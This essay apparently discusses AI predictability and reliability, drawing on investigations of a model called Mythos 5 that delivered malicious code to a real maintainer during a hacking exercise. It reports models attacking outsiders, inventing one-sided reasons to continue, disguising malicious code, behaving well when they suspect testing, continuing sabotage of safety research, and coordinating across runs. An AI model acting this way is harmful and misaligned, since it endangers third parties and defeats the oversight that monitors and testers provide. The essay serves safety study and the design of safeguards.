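The transcripts showed what Mythos 5 had done, so the investigators did not need to predict anything to find that out. To learn why it had done it, they needed to know what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. An exact rerun could not have shown them that, because it would only have repeated the same attack.

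Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, compared rates instead. When an agent's record of a long task gets too big, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to Mythos 5's commands, so the replays could not harm anyone.

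The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The investigators ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added evidence, from none to 16 pieces. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25.

Because the samples are small, three attacks in 25 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, so it's unclear exactly how well the instruction worked. But the drop from 25 attacks to 3 is much too large to be chance. The investigators identified something that changed the model's behaviour, even though they couldn't forecast any single replay.

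They also stopped the model at the same points and asked it about the maintainer. With about four pieces of evidence, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it still attacked when it resumed work. Five other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did, although rewording the question nearly eliminated the gap for some of them.

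When Mythos 5 did claim that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. For example, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

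### When a failure rate misleads

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, repeating each several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and four other models in between 0.3 and 8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did so in 500 runs, nor did Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in 300.

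If the runs were independent, these two results would put the failure rates below about 0.6 and 1 per cent. But the models stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is more reassuring.

Even that is uncertain, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested, though Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may fail much more often in real use.

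Tests can also overstate how often a model would attack in the real world. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's public release, in which the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It concluded in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. The comparison with earlier models can still be a useful warning, even if the exact attack rate is unreliable.

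A measured failure rate can also mislead if the system has several modes of behaviour and the tests cover only one. For example, an agent might fail once in 100,000 uses in its normal mode, but 20 per cent of the time in a rare mode that occurs once in a thousand uses. In a million uses it would fail about 210 times, 200 of them in the rare mode, but 3,000 tests in the normal mode would probably find no failures. If people then gave the agent harder work and the rare mode became 50 times as common, the unchanged model would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

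Real models can behave differently depending on what has already happened in a run. In UK AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview never started to sabotage safety research by itself, but it continued existing sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6 did.

A measured failure rate also depends heavily on which runs one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four serious cases, or one in 120 million. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21 per cent of runs. All of these figures are correct, but they count somewhat different events,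 and none of them is a general failure rate for Claude.

Runs may not be independent either. During AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. When one failure makes others more likely, a thousand runs provide less information than a thousand independent runs would.

Finally, a failure rate doesn't show how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures by agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that fails in 2 per cent of runs by formatting a report badly is safer than one that fails in 0.01 per cent by deleting a hospital's records.

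### Ruling something out

A guarantee that something never happens has to cover every possible run, so a perfect forecast of one run is not enough. Chaos doesn't prevent such guarantees. The logistic map is chaotic at r = 3.9, but we can prove without forecasting x that it never exceeds 0.975 after the first step, because r·x(1 − x) is never more than r/4.

The most practical guarantees about AI agents come from limiting what they can reach. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, however erratic its reasoning is. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

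Such a guarantee depends on the equipment working and on people setting it up correctly. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and the connection was live.

Dishonesty is much harder to rule out, because nobody can define it precisely enough for engineers to block it. Proving that a model's internal state is stable doesn't rule it out, because the model could still settle on a misleading answer.

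### Supervising a long run

An agent's supervisor has to notice trouble and stop it before it does serious damage. In AISI's exercise, the misconduct went on from 25 to 28 July. On the 28th, a general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. If someone had been watching the exercise as it ran, they could have acted days earlier, even with no better forecast of what the agents would do.

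Chaos matters here mainly because it can shorten how long a forecast stays accurate. If an agent's plans can change completely within ten steps, checking them every hundred steps is not often enough. A single command can also delete a database or publish private information before the next check. Supervisors can require the agent to get approval before taking such actions, which works even if they didn't predict the request.

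A monitor also has to interpret a model's actions correctly. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Predicting the model's next word more exactly would not have corrected the monitor's mistake.

It would help if an agent could detect when it was about to fail and ask for assistance. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines predictability as this ability, separate from consistency, which means doing the same thing each time. An agent can act differently each time and still detect when it is unsure. According to the paper, more capable agents don't automatically become more reliable.

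### Are the failures incoherent or systematic?

An AI system could be dangerous because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it behaves erratically. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of models' error is of each kind. The name comes from a 2023 essay in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, suggested that more intelligent entities are less coherent, acting more like a "hot mess" than like something with a single goal.

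The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The "error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

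The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. This could be partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, variance still made up more of the error in the longer ones, although accuracy was about the same.

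Model size had a mixed effect on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

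Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They point out that a language model is a dynamical system, that few dynamical systems behave as if they were pursuing a fixed goal, and that variation tends to build up over a run unless something corrects it. This resembles the argument from chaos, but they didn't measure whether small differences grow. Much of the variance they measured came from random choices of words and, in some tests, from different examples in the prompt.

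The main weakness of the measure is that it treats rare failures as incoherent even when they are purposeful. Suppose a model either behaves well, scored 1, or causes harm, scored 0, and it causes harm with probability p. Its bias squared is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is

p(1 − p) / (p² + p(1 − p)) = 1 − p

A model's behaviour can vary between runs and still be well organised within each one. A model that carries out the same careful sabotage in one run out of a hundred would score 0.99. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 replays, which gives a score of 0.88, and in one of those replays it worked out how to disguise its malicious code.

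This doesn't account for the finding about longer reasoning, because the longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. But it means high incoherence isn't evidence that rare failures will be harmless or aimless. The models also date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

Another limit, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tests had clear right answers, so there was little risk that training had rewarded the wrong thing. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable. Mythos 5's one-sided arguments about the maintainer may be an example.

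They also found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

### Other reasons why AI is hard to predict

Much of the unpredictability that worries safety researchers would exist without chaos. For example, a model may encounter a situation unlike anything in its training. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes how AlphaStar, a program that beat top players of the video game StarCraft II, couldn't adapt to unfamiliar maps. In some matches it also incorrectly evaluated whether it was winning and played erratically. Testing a program in a wider range of situations helps with this kind of failure, but measuring its state more precisely would not.

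A model may also have a goal that nobody intended. Its behaviour then surprises people who assume it has a different goal, but someone who knew the real one might predict it easily. Similarly, a model that recognises tests may follow a simple rule, such as behaving well only when watched, which surprises testers because they see only how it behaves during tests.

As with the Game of Life, people have to run some other systems to see what they will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its result faster than going through its steps. His best-known example is Rule 30, which produces rows of black and white cells. The colour of each cell depends only on three cells in the row above, but nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the central column.

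Irreducibility and chaos are different problems. With chaos, the forecaster doesn't know the starting state exactly. With irreducibility, the forecaster may know it exactly and still has to do all the work. The logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic but has a shortcut:

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ × arcsin √x₀)

This formula gives the value at any step n without calculating the earlier ones. Conversely, a long computation may have no shortcut even though the computer's circuits correct small electrical errors.

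If AI models are irreducible, nobody can work out everything they will do just by studying their design. Operators can still test a copy first, on as many inputs as time and computing power allow. Some facts about an irreducible system may also be easy to establish. For example, a program with no access to a printer won't print anything, whatever it computes.

In 2019, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people can't predict everything a smarter system will do. If a person could always predict a superintelligent machine's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is smarter.

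The argument does not depend on chaos, and it is somewhat persuasive, since a person who could foresee every move of a world-class chess program would not lose to it. But Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to predict the outcome a smarter system will reach without predicting its individual actions. For example, a beginner can be nearly certain that the chess program will win. The argument also assumes that the person predicts by thinking alone, but someone who is bad at chess can find out the program's next move by running a second copy of it.

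So the argument makes it implausible that people could approve a superintelligence's actions by predicting each one unaided. It doesn't rule out limiting what the machine can reach or checking its work afterwards. Checking a proof, for instance, is often easier than finding it.

### How much does chaos add?

The strongest reason to take chaos seriously is that it could cause failures that are rare, severe and impossible to reproduce. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous decision once in 100,000 runs because of an unlucky combination of rounding errors, earlier word choices and something on a website. Ordinary testing will probably miss it. If the operators didn't save the agent's state and the website has since changed, they can't reproduce the failure and may never find its cause.

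They will also struggle to show that they have fixed it, because they would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it had become any rarer. If future AI systems were strongly chaotic and ran on analogue hardware, which doesn't allow exact reruns, accidents would be much harder to investigate than they are today.

Chaos could make an AI agent's runs hard to repeat, which is a real problem, but random sampling and a changing internet already do this. Operators can make runs easier to repeat by saving the agent's state, the random numbers it uses and all its inputs.

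Chaos also makes some imagined dangers less likely. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined superintelligence says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events, and the machine ends up with factories for deadly weapons. Chaos would make such a plan unreliable, however intelligent the machine was. AI Impacts admits that few people's concerns about AI rest on stories like this.

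The best argument that chaos is a minor issue for AI safety starts from how people trust one another. Nobody can predict what a surgeon or a pilot will think a minute from now, and their brains may well be chaotic. Hospitals and airlines can still trust them because they have training, track records, checklists and colleagues who can intervene.

The comparison with humans is limited because people have long experience of each other, while AI systems are new and may fail in unfamiliar ways. A company can also run millions of copies of one model, so a bad disposition could cause harm in many places at once. But these differences would matter just as much if every run were exactly predictable, because they concern what the system tends to do and how widely people use it.

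A predictable system can still be unsafe. A network that always settles to the same state may settle to a harmful one. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays when its summary included all 16 pieces of evidence but no instruction to stop, so anyone who had seen the first few replays could have predicted the later attacks.
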